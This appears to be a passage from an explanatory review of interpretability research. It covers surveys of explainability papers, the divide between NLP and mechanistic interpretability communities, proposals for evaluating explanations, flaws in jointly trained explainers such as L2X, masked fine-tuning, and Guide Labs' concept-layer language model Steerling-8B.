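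For other models with readable parts, a reader also needs to know whether each part determines the output and whether its label describes it accurately. Concept leakage can make a label misleading even when the model computes every prediction from the concepts. Labels in tabular data can also mislead. The pneumonia data, for example, recorded normal heart rates as 0.

### Explaining a model that people can read

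Pinto and Paquette argue that even a linear model or a decision tree needs an explanation to connect it with its user. A tree with 10 yes-or-no questions in a row can have 1,024 endings, and no applicant will read them all. A lender could show an applicant only the questions that led to her result. This would describe the tree's decision exactly, but it could still mislead her.

The earlier rule, that either of two unpaid debts is enough for a refusal, can be written as a tree that checks for debt A first and checks for debt B only if the applicant doesn't have debt A. An applicant with both debts would learn that she was refused because of debt A. If she paid it off and applied again, she would be refused because of debt B. She needed to know whether paying off debt A would help, and someone had to work that out from the tree.

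Readers can also misread the weights of a linear model. The weight for income is 1,000 times smaller if income is in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, so a reader can't tell from the weights alone which features matter most. When two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, the models $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ all give the same predictions on that data. Someone who sees only $2x_1$ might decide that $x_2$ is unrelated to the outcome. An explanation could prevent that mistake by mentioning the correlation between the features.

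Some models are small enough to need very little explaining. Rudin describes a scoring system for re-arrest within three years that has five lines, each adding or subtracting one point for a fact such as the person's age at release. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9 per cent, and 2 means 73.1 per cent. A judge could check the sum by hand, but it would take an experiment to find out whether she would then make better decisions. In the tests with New York flats, people who could see a model's weights sometimes corrected its worst mistake less than people who couldn't.

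## Why the three are usually pursued separately

Someone has to build Rudin's scoring system, work out what a score means for a defendant, and test whether judges decide better with it. One team could do all three, but few teams do.

The best evidence comes from Moshkovitz and colleagues, who surveyed papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. They searched the abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable", then used a language model to pick out 617 papers that were mainly about explaining models and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do.

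| Claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Shows a practical effect, such as finding a fault in a model | 76% |
| Tests whether explanations are faithful | 56% |
| Proposes a new way to measure explanations | 17% |
| Reports a user study | 11% |
| Formally defines interpretability or explainability | 11% |
| Simulates a user study | 4% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues give the years as 2023 and 2024, although their ICLR papers come from 2024 and 2025. They checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 69 to 97 per cent. Errors distort the smallest figures most. If the language model wrongly answered "yes" for 12 per cent of the papers without a user study, the reported share would be 12 per cent even if no paper included one. The real error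 is probably smaller here, because user studies are easy to recognise. "Formal definition" is a vaguer category, and the reported share of papers with one ranged from 7 to 16 per cent between conferences.

Moshkovitz and colleagues report a separate total for each question, so their survey doesn't give the number of papers that combine several activities. But since 77 per cent of the papers proposed a method and 56 per cent tested faithfulness, at least 33 per cent did both. The share that both proposed a method and ran a user study could be from 0 to 11 per cent. Researchers therefore often develop a method and test its faithfulness in the same paper, and the clearest gap is between this work and work with users.

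The language model also classed half of the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanation. This is surprising, because Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise post-hoc methods. Either their figures cover a wider field than the one they criticise, or the language model applied the term "interpretable" more loosely than they do.

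Their second survey asked 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Nine had used only interpretable models, so the main results, including those mentioned earlier, cover the other 34. Even if those 34 were a random sample, the margin of error for the 44.1 per cent who didn't know how to check an explanation's quality would be about 17 percentage points. Only 9 of the 43 had used both interpretable models and post-hoc methods in the same project.

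None of the nine people who used only interpretable models had used a quantitative metric to check their explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues say this fits the view that such models are faithful by construction. But three of the nine said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and concept leakage shows that a model with a readable design can still give unfaithful explanations.

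### Ready-made models

People who have to explain a model often had no say in its design. A firm that rents access to a large language model can't make the model's developers add a concept bottleneck, and training a comparable model of its own would cost far too much. Post-hoc explanation may be the firm's only choice.

This is less convincing for tables of data. A bank with its own loan records could train an additive model on them. Neither survey shows why a bank might not, because respondents explained why they had chosen a particular method within a class but not why they had chosen that class. Of the 34 respondents, 18 cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and 10 cited rigorous research. Convenience may well matter as much when people decide whether to build an interpretable model or explain an existing one. But only six of the 34 worked in industry,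 so their answers are weak evidence about firms.

Ready-made models also can't explain why researchers who do build interpretable models so rarely test them with users.

### The cost of user studies

Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, on anecdotal evidence, that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive. Hase and Bansal's experiments, described earlier, for example, had 32 students and margins of error of mostly 8 to 13 percentage points. Halving those margins would require about four times as many students, or 128, each taking the same long test.

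Cost can't be the whole reason, because a researcher can simulate a user study with a language model fairly cheaply, yet only 4 per cent of the papers did so. Customs also seem to differ between fields. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined another 79 papers from CVPR 2025, a computer-vision conference, and 108 from ACL 2025, a language-processing conference. About 19 per cent of the CVPR papers and 20 per cent of the ACL papers reported a user study, nearly twice the share at the three machine-learning conferences.

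User studies are even more common in human–computer interaction, the field that studies how people use software. Moshkovitz and colleagues did not count papers from its conferences, so part of the gap they found is due to their choice of conferences. A method's developers may publish at one conference while the people who test such methods with users publish at another.

The two fields also start from different concerns. Researchers in human–computer interaction have long linked explanations with control, because people who can see what is wrong with a system but can't change it become frustrated. Machine-learning papers often don't specify who will act on an explanation or what that person is allowed to change. A developer could edit the pneumonia model, for example, whereas an admitting doctor could only overrule its predictions.

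### New methods and publication

A paper with a new method can end with a table showing that the method outperforms others. A careful test of existing methods may show that none of them works, and a user study may show no significant difference. Reviewers may well prefer the first kind of result, and Moshkovitz and colleagues want them to give more credit for defining problems and designing evaluations.

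The 77 per cent figure is weak evidence that reviewers prefer new methods, because it covers only accepted papers. If 77 per cent of submitted papers also proposed new methods, reviewers would have shown no preference. Proposing new methods could also be common throughout machine learning. Showing that new methods are easier to publish would require comparing acceptance rates for different kinds of paper.

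How users choose methods after publication may also encourage the habit. If they choose methods that are popular and come with good software, a researcher would get more attention by writing another convenient package than by testing an old one more carefully.

### Two communities with different words

Researchers in language processing were publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016. Their workshop for this work, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018, and their main conference added a track for it in 2020. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how a second community grew up alongside these researchers.

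Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits in image models from work on saliency maps. In 2021 researchers in this area turned to language models. Many who joined them came from outside language processing, and often joined because they feared AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many language-processing researchers didn't know this community existed.

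When its members began to publish at academic conferences, established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing old tools. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the same dispute and reports the newcomers' reply that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight than earlier work.

Researchers' labels for their methods became confusing. Probing is older than mechanistic interpretability, but many people now count it as a mechanistic method. One popular guide classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to a paper called ROME, but classed ROME itself as non-mechanistic. Two other teams had already applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that "mechanistic" sometimes describes a paper's authors rather than its methods. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tries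 to settle the term's meaning by requiring, among other things, that explanations be causal and falsifiable, which would separate the field from concept-based work.

In early 2023 one AI safety researcher argued that their own community concentrated on a few topics, read too little outside work and gave new names to old problems. The main example was neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Safety researchers discussed these under the names "polysemanticity" and "superposition", while other researchers had been studying much the same problem since 2012 as "entanglement". The older work included ways to train networks with less entangled representations, which a newcomer who knew only the newer terms could easily miss.

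The critic also found it odd that the safety community worked so little on interpretable models, since researchers can combine such models with post-hoc methods. That complaint applies less now that OpenAI has worked on weight-sparse transformers.

Other safety researchers objected that academics always complain about missing citations, and that two groups with different names for a problem may notice different things about it. They said that to prove duplication, the critic would have to find older papers with essentially the same experiments. In one disputed case, researchers who had developed a way to test claims about a network's mechanisms said that they knew the earlier work well but had forgotten to cite it, and that they considered their own work importantly different. The critic replied that the new vocabulary had confused people, including the critic.

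The objectors are right that missing citations don't prove duplicated work. The history of random baselines is better evidence that the two communities were slow to share lessons about testing. Probes had scored well even on random activations, and by 2019 this had led language-processing researchers to call for proper baselines. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues were still arguing for random baselines for sparse autoencoders.

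Saphra and Wiegreffe support their account mainly with examples and social-media posts, so it is harder to say how far apart the communities are. A citation study could measure the distance. *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks* (2024) measures how often current areas of explainability research cite the fields they grew out of.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe the two communities moving closer. The communities invite each other's speakers, and many language-processing researchers now call their own work mechanistic, partly because the label attracts students and grants. But even a complete merger wouldn't bring building, explaining and testing together. Both communities have mostly studied finished models, so the split between them can account for duplicated explanation methods much better than it can account for the shortage of user studies.

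### The case for dividing the work

Some separation is useful because designing a sparse network and running a fair experiment with doctors take different skills, and few people have both. People who invent a method also have a reason to choose tests that favour it. Several of the most informative results described earlier, such as the randomisation tests of saliency maps and the experiments on attention, came from researchers who tested methods already in use.

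Potts wants the field to continue in the same "creative, chaotic way", with careful theory alongside exploratory experiments. One of his examples is the induction head, an attention head that helps a transformer continue repeated patterns. In the text "ABABA", it finds an earlier "A" and helps the model predict that "B" comes next. Potts says this discovery led to better state-space models, an alternative to transformers. The researchers who found induction heads didn't have to show in the same paper that the finding would be useful. But Potts doesn't think curiosity is enough, and he also asks for deeper theory, studies of behaviour that people care about, and more concrete improvements to models.

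A related argument is that methods often come before theory. Researchers discovered many of the designs behind modern neural networks by trial and error, and theorists are still trying to explain why they work. If interpretability develops the same way, definitions and standards will emerge from the methods that remain in use.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider this unlikely. In deep learning, predictive accuracy showed which designs were better even when nobody knew why. They think interpretability has no such measure, so more methods will only add to the confusion. They want definitions and evaluation to take priority, but they aren't asking researchers to stop developing methods.

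Their reply goes slightly too far, because planted cues and circuit benchmarks do let researchers compare some methods, at least for narrow kinds of faithfulness. The reply is much more persuasive about usefulness, because a user study of one task is weak evidence about another, and hardly anyone repeats the study with each new method.

The division of labour works only if test results affect which methods people build and use. So far this seems to happen too rarely. Fewer than a third of the practitioners said they had chosen a method because rigorous research supported it.

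### Task-grounded evaluation and a checklist

To connect cheap automatic measures with work that matters to people, Moshkovitz and colleagues propose *task-grounded objective evaluation*. Researchers would treat a measure as a hypothesis about one task, and would have to show that it predicts how well people do that task. For doctors who check a diagnostic model, the procedure might look like this:

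1. Give doctors explanations from several methods and record how many of the model's errors they catch with each.
2. Compute an automatic score, such as comprehensiveness, for the same methods.
3. Check whether the methods with higher scores helped the doctors more.
4. If they did, use the score to select new methods for this task, and test the best of them with doctors.

Doshi-Velez and Kim had already asked for this kind of evidence in 2017, when they set out their levels of evaluation. Under the proposal, researchers would also have to validate each measure separately for each task. Only 12 of the 34 practitioners in the survey had used a quantitative metric. Moshkovitz and colleagues attribute this to the lack of proof that existing metrics matter in real work, though some respondents may not have known about the metrics.

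Validation would need a good deal of data. Four methods can appear in 24 different orders, so a worthless score has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them exactly as the doctors' results do. If researchers tried ten unrelated worthless scores, the chance that at least one would match perfectly is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{23}{24}\right)^{10} \approx 0.35$$

They would therefore have to compare many methods, or confirm the result with new doctors, before trusting the score. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that task-grounded measures can't fully replace studies with people.

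They also offer authors and reviewers a checklist of five requirements:

1. **A clear definition.** The paper states precisely what its explanations are meant to achieve and for whom. Work on counterfactual explanations does this by looking for the smallest feasible change that would reverse a decision. A paper that promises "human-understandable concepts" without defining a concept does not.
2. **Falsifiable claims.** Some possible experiment could prove the main claim wrong, as the randomisation tests could for saliency maps.
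3. **Faithfulness.** The paper tests its explanations against the model, preferably in several ways, and doesn't treat an attractive picture as proof.
4. **A practical application.** The paper describes a concrete use and doesn't merely say that explanations increase trust.
5. **Evaluation in context.** The intended users try the explanations in the intended setting. If that isn't possible, the authors may use a measure that someone has validated for the task.

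Moshkovitz and colleagues say that earlier papers have met each requirement separately, but that perhaps none has met all five. The pneumonia study would fail the last requirement because Caruana and colleagues report no trial with doctors, yet it remains one of the field's most useful examples. A reviewer who rejected every paper that missed a requirement would reject a lot of good work. The list is more useful for seeing what a line of research still lacks, which a different team could supply.

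The checklist also doesn't suit research that studies a model's internals mainly to understand deep learning, which Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt. The exemption is reasonable, but reviewers must then decide whether a paper on circuits aims only at scientific understanding or also claims a benefit to someone.

### Interpretation as model evaluation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose using explanations to test models. A benchmark measures how often a model is right, but two models can get the same score in very different ways, and one may fail when conditions change. Lee and colleagues think interpretation could find the causes of known faults, detect bad reasoning behind good answers, and predict failures that nobody has seen yet. They say that interpretive claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive to do this.

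The main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Spanish requires a gender, so a masculine translation isn't wrong in itself, but it's a problem if the model chose it because the sentence mentions a doctor. Suppose every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor. If researchers find a neuron that makes the translation masculine, it could be detecting either "doctor" or "male".

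| Person in the sentence | Neuron detects "doctor" | Neuron detects "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Active | Active |
| Female doctor | Active | Inactive |
| Male nurse | Inactive | Active |

If the neuron detects "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, but if it detects "male", its activity is no evidence of bias. Repeating the experiment on sentences like those in the training data would always support both interpretations, because every doctor in such sentences is male. Testing sentences about female doctors and male nurses could prove one interpretation wrong, because the two predict different results for them.

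Lee and colleagues argue that a reliable interpretation of a neuron could reveal bias in a single translation, whereas a behavioural test needs many. But researchers would first need many sentences to establish what the neuron does, and they could use those same sentences to test the translations directly. Interpretation would have an advantage later, if the neuron kept the same role in new situations and monitoring it took less work than running further tests.

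Current explanations often don't meet this standard. Lee and colleagues describe three problems with the features that researchers find inside models: changing one may affect several behaviours, the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several different features may appear to control the same behaviour. Developers can't safely repair a model by editing a feature with these problems.

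Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three standards, and none meets all of them. They rate concept bottlenecks as falsifiable, probing as reproducible, and no family as clearly predictive. In their ratings, sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and attention fails on all three standards. These ratings are judgements, not the results of a common test. In support of concept bottlenecks, they write that experts improved the knee X-ray model's performance by correcting it, but Koh and colleagues had only simulated the corrections with recorded readings.

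Rating whole families may also be a mistake, because the standards apply to individual claims. Gao and colleagues' account of the bracket circuit correctly predicted errors on long lists, but other accounts of circuits have predicted nothing new.

This proposal would bring explanation and testing closer together, but it doesn't require anyone to show that an explanation helps its users. A claim about a neuron could meet all three standards and still be useless to a translator. Neither proposal changes how developers build models, although an explanation is easier to check if they have trained the model with that check in mind.

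## Training models so that their explanations can be checked

Developers can prepare a model for a faithfulness test by training it on the kinds of input the test uses. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) argues for more research of this sort because its authors think both established approaches have disappointed. They see post-hoc research as a cycle of new methods and papers that debunk them. Interpretable neural networks usually have only one readable part. For example, a neural module network answers a question by chaining small networks with names such as "find", "filter" and "find-max-num". A reader can follow the chain, but each small network is a black box that may not do what its name suggests.

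They keep one idea from each side. A model that nobody designed to be explained may have no faithful explanation, and general-purpose networks tend to predict well. They describe three ways to combine these ideas:

- Train a model and its explanations together, so that the explanations become faithful.
- Train a model so that people can easily measure how faithful any explanation of it is.
- Train a model to explain its own answers.

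In each case, researchers start with an ordinary network and change how they train it, but don't restrict its structure. They hope the network will still predict as well as before.

### Training a predictor and an explainer together

One way to train explanations is to use two networks. A *selector* looks at the whole input and picks a few features. A *predictor* sees only those features and predicts the label. The selected features serve as the explanation, and the training maximises

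$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x_S) - \lambda\,|S|\big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of features that the selector picks, $x_S$ is the input with all other features blanked out, $q(y \mid x_S)$ is the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each extra feature. Once trained, the selector explains a new case in a single step, whereas LIME and Shapley values need many runs of the model.

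In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found a serious flaw in this design. They trained L2X, a method of this kind, on images of handwritten digits and let it select only one of the 784 pixels in each image. The predictor still got 96.0 per cent of the digits right, although no single pixel can identify a digit.

The information came from which pixel the selector chose. Suppose the selector picks the seventh pixel whenever it recognises a seven. The predictor can then ignore the pixel's brightness and learn that "seventh pixel" means "seven". This code does very well on the training objective, because accuracy is high and the explanation is as short as possible. But the highlighted pixel has nothing to do with why the image looks like a seven.

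Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective can favor such codes. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal solution never selects more than one feature. When labels are uncertain, different patterns of selected pixels can encode different probabilities, and 784 pixels allow an enormous number of patterns.

The same design can also leave out a feature that matters in every case. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. If a patient with chest pain has abnormal troponin, a heart scan best predicts the risk of death, but if troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. The selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the relevant scan. The predictor then learns that receiving a heart scan means troponin was abnormal. Troponin never appears in the explanation, even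 though the choice of scan depended on it. In three simulated datasets with a feature like this, three jointly trained methods selected it in only 24 to 62 per cent of cases.

Retraining a network on the selected features, as in the remove-and-retrain test, doesn't expose the problem, because the new network can learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues instead trained an independent evaluator, called EVAL-X, on images with a random half of the pixels blanked out. The pattern of blanks is unrelated to the digit, so the evaluator has to use the remaining pixels. They then gave it the pixels each selector had picked. The selectors included INVASE, another published method, and BASE-X, a jointly trained method they built for comparison.

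| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Predictions from the pixels L2X selected were only slightly more accurate than guessing, which would be right about 10 per cent of the time. Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X as a remedy. Its predictor learns only from random selections of features, and its selector learns to pick features on which that predictor does well. Since the predictor never trains on the selector's choices, the two can't develop a code that conveys the answer through the choice of features. In the simulated data, REAL-X selected the deciding feature every time. It also picked more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7 per cent of its selections in one dataset, compared with 1.3 per cent for INVASE.

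REAL-X had an advantage in the digit test because its predictor is trained the same way as the evaluator. Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank the methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays, some of which showed an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. But the radiologists judged whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

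Even without a code, the selector remains a black box that receives the whole image. If a digit could be a one or a seven, the selector might classify it as a seven for reasons nobody can see, and then select only the pixels that favour seven. The predictor would also output seven, and the explanation would leave out the evidence for a one.

Madsen and colleagues add that a trained explainer may give unfaithful explanations of unusual inputs. They point to a 2023 proposal by Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, which replaces the selector with a fixed algorithm. The algorithm removes features that the prediction doesn't need, and the model learns to predict from the few left. Because the algorithm isn't trained, a code is much less likely to develop. Researchers still have to define a measure of faithfulness that is simple enough to train on, and check that the explanations stay faithful on inputs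 unlike the training data.

### Making removal tests valid

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) change the model rather than the explanation. They train it on texts with missing words, so that the gaps in a removal test are no longer out-of-distribution.

They start from RoBERTa, a language model that learned by filling in blanks. During that training, a special mask token typically replaces about 15 per cent of the words. Developers then *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a particular task, such as classifying film reviews. Ordinary fine-tuning uses complete texts, so the model may forget how to handle masks, and a removal test can mask anything up to the whole text. *Masked fine-tuning* changes this step:

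1. Leave half of the examples in each training batch as they are.
2. For every other example, draw a masking rate at random between 0 and 100 per cent, and mask that share of its tokens.
3. Train the model to give the right label for both halves.

Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce accuracy on complete texts, but the models needed up to about twice as many passes through the data. On two artificial datasets, the larger version of RoBERTa failed to learn the task in up to three of five runs.

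Two checks suggested that masked fine-tuning had prepared the models for masked text. When every token is masked, only the length of the text is left, so a model that handles masks properly should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than this baseline, while models with masked fine-tuning reached it. For partly masked texts, Madsen and colleagues compared the model's internal values with those it produces on randomly masked texts, and used a statistical test to flag any text whose values were unusual. They tested each explanation method separately, because a text that has lost its most important words differs from one with random gaps. With masked fine-tuning, the texts almost always passed. This is reassuring but not proof, because the test could have missed a problem.

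The faithfulness test then works as follows:

1. Score every token with the explanation method and mask the top 10 per cent.
2. Score the remaining tokens again and mask the next 10 per cent.
3. Continue until the whole text is masked, and record the model's performance at each step.
4. Do the same with tokens chosen at random. The method's score is the area between the two performance curves.

Rescoring the tokens at each step matters when two of them have the same effect. In the earlier example, where either of two debts is enough for a refusal, both score 0 until one is removed. The other then scores 1, so the test removes it next.

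Each trial requires only another run of the model, so Madsen and colleagues could also search directly for the masking order with the best score. *Beam search* keeps a few of the best partial orders, extends each by one token, keeps the best results, and repeats. The table gives the area between the curves, which is the average performance gap in percentage points. "Signed" methods separate tokens that support the label from tokens that count against it.

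| Method | Film-review sentences | Questions about artificial stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, overall size | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Removing one token, size of effect only | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Removing one token, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Signed methods score much higher partly because they can reverse a prediction. Masking only the negative words in a negative review, for example, leaves words that favour a positive label. Performance then drops below its level on completely masked text, which Madsen and colleagues had treated as the lowest an ideal unsigned method could reach. Beam search scored 187 per cent on the film reviews relative to that ideal. They acknowledge that comparing signed and unsigned methods may be unfair.

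They believe masked fine-tuning also makes explanations more faithful, particularly those that work by removing tokens. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it directly because their measurement isn't valid without masked fine-tuning. They did compare their scores with those from a version of remove-and-retrain. On the film reviews, the gradient scored 40.4 per cent of the ideal with their method and 26.1 per cent with retraining, though the two figures describe different models.

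Masked fine-tuning may also change the process that an explanation is supposed to describe. Training a model to answer with words missing can lead it to learn several ways of reaching the same answer. Masking a word it normally relies on could then have little effect, because the model can reach the answer another way. The test still measures the model that people will use, which is an advantage over remove-and-retrain, but the results may not apply to the model that ordinary training would have produced.

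The approach suits classifiers built on models like RoBERTa. Most chatbots generate text from left to right and are not trained with mask tokens. Madsen and colleagues suggest that developers could add masks when training these models, but expect this to be harder.

### Five conditions for a language model

Guide Labs went further and trained a whole language model on masked text. Steerling-8B, the model with concept layers mentioned earlier, is a *diffusion* language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, sometimes more than one at a time. The company chose this design partly because masks, which the model has seen throughout training, can then represent missing information. In their August 2026 report on Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues set out five conditions that an explanation of a model should meet.

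| Condition | What it requires | What supports it in Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The things the explanation names take part in computing the output | The design of the concept layer |
| Agreement | The explanation correctly predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it | The arithmetic of the concept layer, for one kind of change |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the changes used in the test | Training on masked text |
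| Interpretation | The name and description of each concept say accurately what it stands for in the model | Training on labelled text, plus measurements |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | Training penalties, plus measurements |

Nativeness, agreement and validity concern the numbers in an explanation, while interpretation and coverage concern whether a person can learn anything from them. Concept leakage shows why both groups are necessary. If the "sports" concept also carries information about gender, an explanation may perfectly predict the effect of removing "sports", but the name will still mislead readers.

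### Labelling more than a trillion tokens

To train the concept layer, Guide Labs needed text labelled with concepts, and no suitable collection existed. It built one in three stages:

1. The company split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each one. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
2. A program grouped the distinct tags into 80,000 clusters. About 17,000 clusters failed a language model's check for coherence. The model named the rest, and the company merged near-duplicates until just over 33,000 concepts remained.
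3. The company trained a smaller network on 2.3 million of the passages to predict their concepts, then used it to label the full training text, about 11 billion passages.

The labels became less accurate at each step. A language model rated how relevant each label was to its passage, from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts 3.50 and the smaller network's predictions 2.94. Steerling-8B learned from those predictions. The company counted a rating of 2 or higher as a success, which means only that the concept is at least minimally present. People who rated small samples gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than the language model's.

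The labels apply to whole passages, but the model needs an activation for each token, a number between 0 and 1. Guide Labs therefore trains it on the probability that a concept occurs at least once in the passage:

$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

If a passage has three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for "sports", the probability for the passage is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.64$. A strong activation at any one token is enough to match a positive label, so the labels don't teach the model where in the passage the concept belongs.

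Guide Labs also studied whether people understand the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, it listed words that are unusually common in passages labelled with that concept. Nine people saw the lists without the labels, named each concept, and rated how clearly the words pointed to a single idea. They found a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of 303 responses and found the words incoherent in 17 per cent.

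Eight people then rated how well names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The company's labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names of similar but wrong concepts averaged between 2.08 and 2.72. The gap between right and wrong names is good evidence that people find the labels meaningful.

But the word lists come from the labelled text, so the company could have run the same study before training Steerling-8B. The study supports the claim that "sports" is a good name for the passages labelled "sports". The interpretation condition also requires the model's own "sports" variable to stand for sports.

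### What the concept layer guarantees

The concept layer sits just before the model's last step. For each position in the text, the transformer produces a list of numbers $h$. The last step turns $h$ into a score, called a *logit*, for every token that could go there, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. The concept layer splits $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

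The first part, $\hat{k}$, is the sum of the named concepts. Each has its own learned direction, which the layer multiplies by the concept's activation. The second, $\hat{u}$, is a similar sum over roughly 100,000 features that the model learns for itself and that have no names. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left. Because the last step is a weighted sum with weights $W_y$ for token $y$, the token's logit splits in the same way:

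$$\ell_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Suppose one concept contributes 2.1 to the logit of a token, another contributes −0.4, and the residual contributes 0.8. The logit is

$$2.1 - 0.4 + 0.8 = 2.5$$

Setting the first concept to zero in the layer, with everything else fixed, will therefore leave a logit of exactly $2.5 - 2.1 = 0.4$. No attribution method for an ordinary deep network guarantees such an exact prediction for the network's inputs.

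The guarantee is limited because the residual is defined as $h$ minus the other two parts, so the sum would be exact for any set of concepts, even random ones. Without an edit, the layer's output equals its input. If someone removed the first concept and the model then recomputed the residual, the residual would rise from 0.8 to 2.9 and the logit would still be 2.5. The residual plays the same role as the error nodes in an attribution graph.

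Guide Labs trains the model to rely on its concepts. During training, it randomly drops the residual so that the model can't depend on it too much. To discourage leakage, it also replaces the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones, always at first and later about half the time. Penalties train the unnamed features to capture what the named concepts miss without repeating what they already contain.

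A concept can also contribute heavily to the winning token's logit but have little effect on its lead over a rival. Suppose the original token has a logit of 2.5, of which the first concept contributes 2.1, and a rival has a logit of 1.5, of which the same concept contributes 1.9. Removing the concept leaves the original token with 0.4 and the rival with −0.4, so the lead falls only from 1.0 to 0.8. To see why the model chose one token over another, a reader needs the difference between each concept's contributions to the two tokens.

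At this size, the concept layer holds about 4 per cent of the model's parameters, and everything below it stays opaque. If "sports" is active, the layer shows how much that concept adds to each possible next token, but not why the transformer activated it or whether it did so for a good reason. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their guarantee as covering particular questions about the model rather than all of its workings.

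Guide Labs uses masks to test how much each word in the prompt affects the output. Replacing a word with a mask is a valid test because the model filled in masked text throughout its training. In practice, Guide Labs scores the words with integrated gradients, using the mask as the baseline. This method computes gradients at points between the mask and the word, which the model never saw in training. If only one word changes from mask to word at a time, its score is still valid, because the gradients add up to the difference between the outputs for two familiar inputs. If all the words change together, the scores depend on how the model responds to the unfamiliar points in between.

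The model also comes with a tool that finds training passages similar to an output. Guide Labs notes that these passages may not have influenced the output. It says the similarity is guaranteed to reflect how the model itself represents text if the same network encodes both the passages and the output. But the tool's index stores encodings from the smaller labelling network, and another learned network translates Steerling-8B's values to match them. The results therefore also depend on how good that translation is.

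### Steering as a test of the concepts

If a direction represents the concept it is named after, adding more of it should make the model write about that concept. Guide Labs tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts late in the first training run. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 both on how strongly the concept was present and on how well the text read.

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
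|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 |
| Adding the concept's direction | 1.072 | 0.972 |

Steering produced slightly more of the concept than prompting did, but the text was much worse. On the company's combined score, prompting scored 1.156 and steering 1.020. About a third of the concepts, mostly less common ones, never became active no matter how strongly the researchers steered.

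Guide Labs attributes the problem to the model never having been steered during training, which made the added direction out-of-distribution. These edits failed the validity condition as the company defines it. To address this, Guide Labs added steering to the next stage of training.

The edit in this test also differs from the one in the example. Guide Labs adds the direction at several layers inside the transformer, and the later layers then transform it in ways that can't be predicted by addition. The exact prediction of 0.4 applies only to an edit in the concept layer itself.

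Removing a concept has side effects too. When the company subtracted a concept about publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been lowering their logits. The company now lowers only the logits that the concept had raised. This works better as a control, but it is not the same as removing the concept.

### The cost in capability

Guide Labs compared models with and without a concept layer across a thousandfold range of computing power, using both diffusion models and ordinary models that predict one token at a time. On its fitted curves, a tenfold increase in computing power cut the error of ordinary models by about 13 per cent without the layer and 15 per cent with it. For diffusion models, the reductions were about 11 and 15 per cent.

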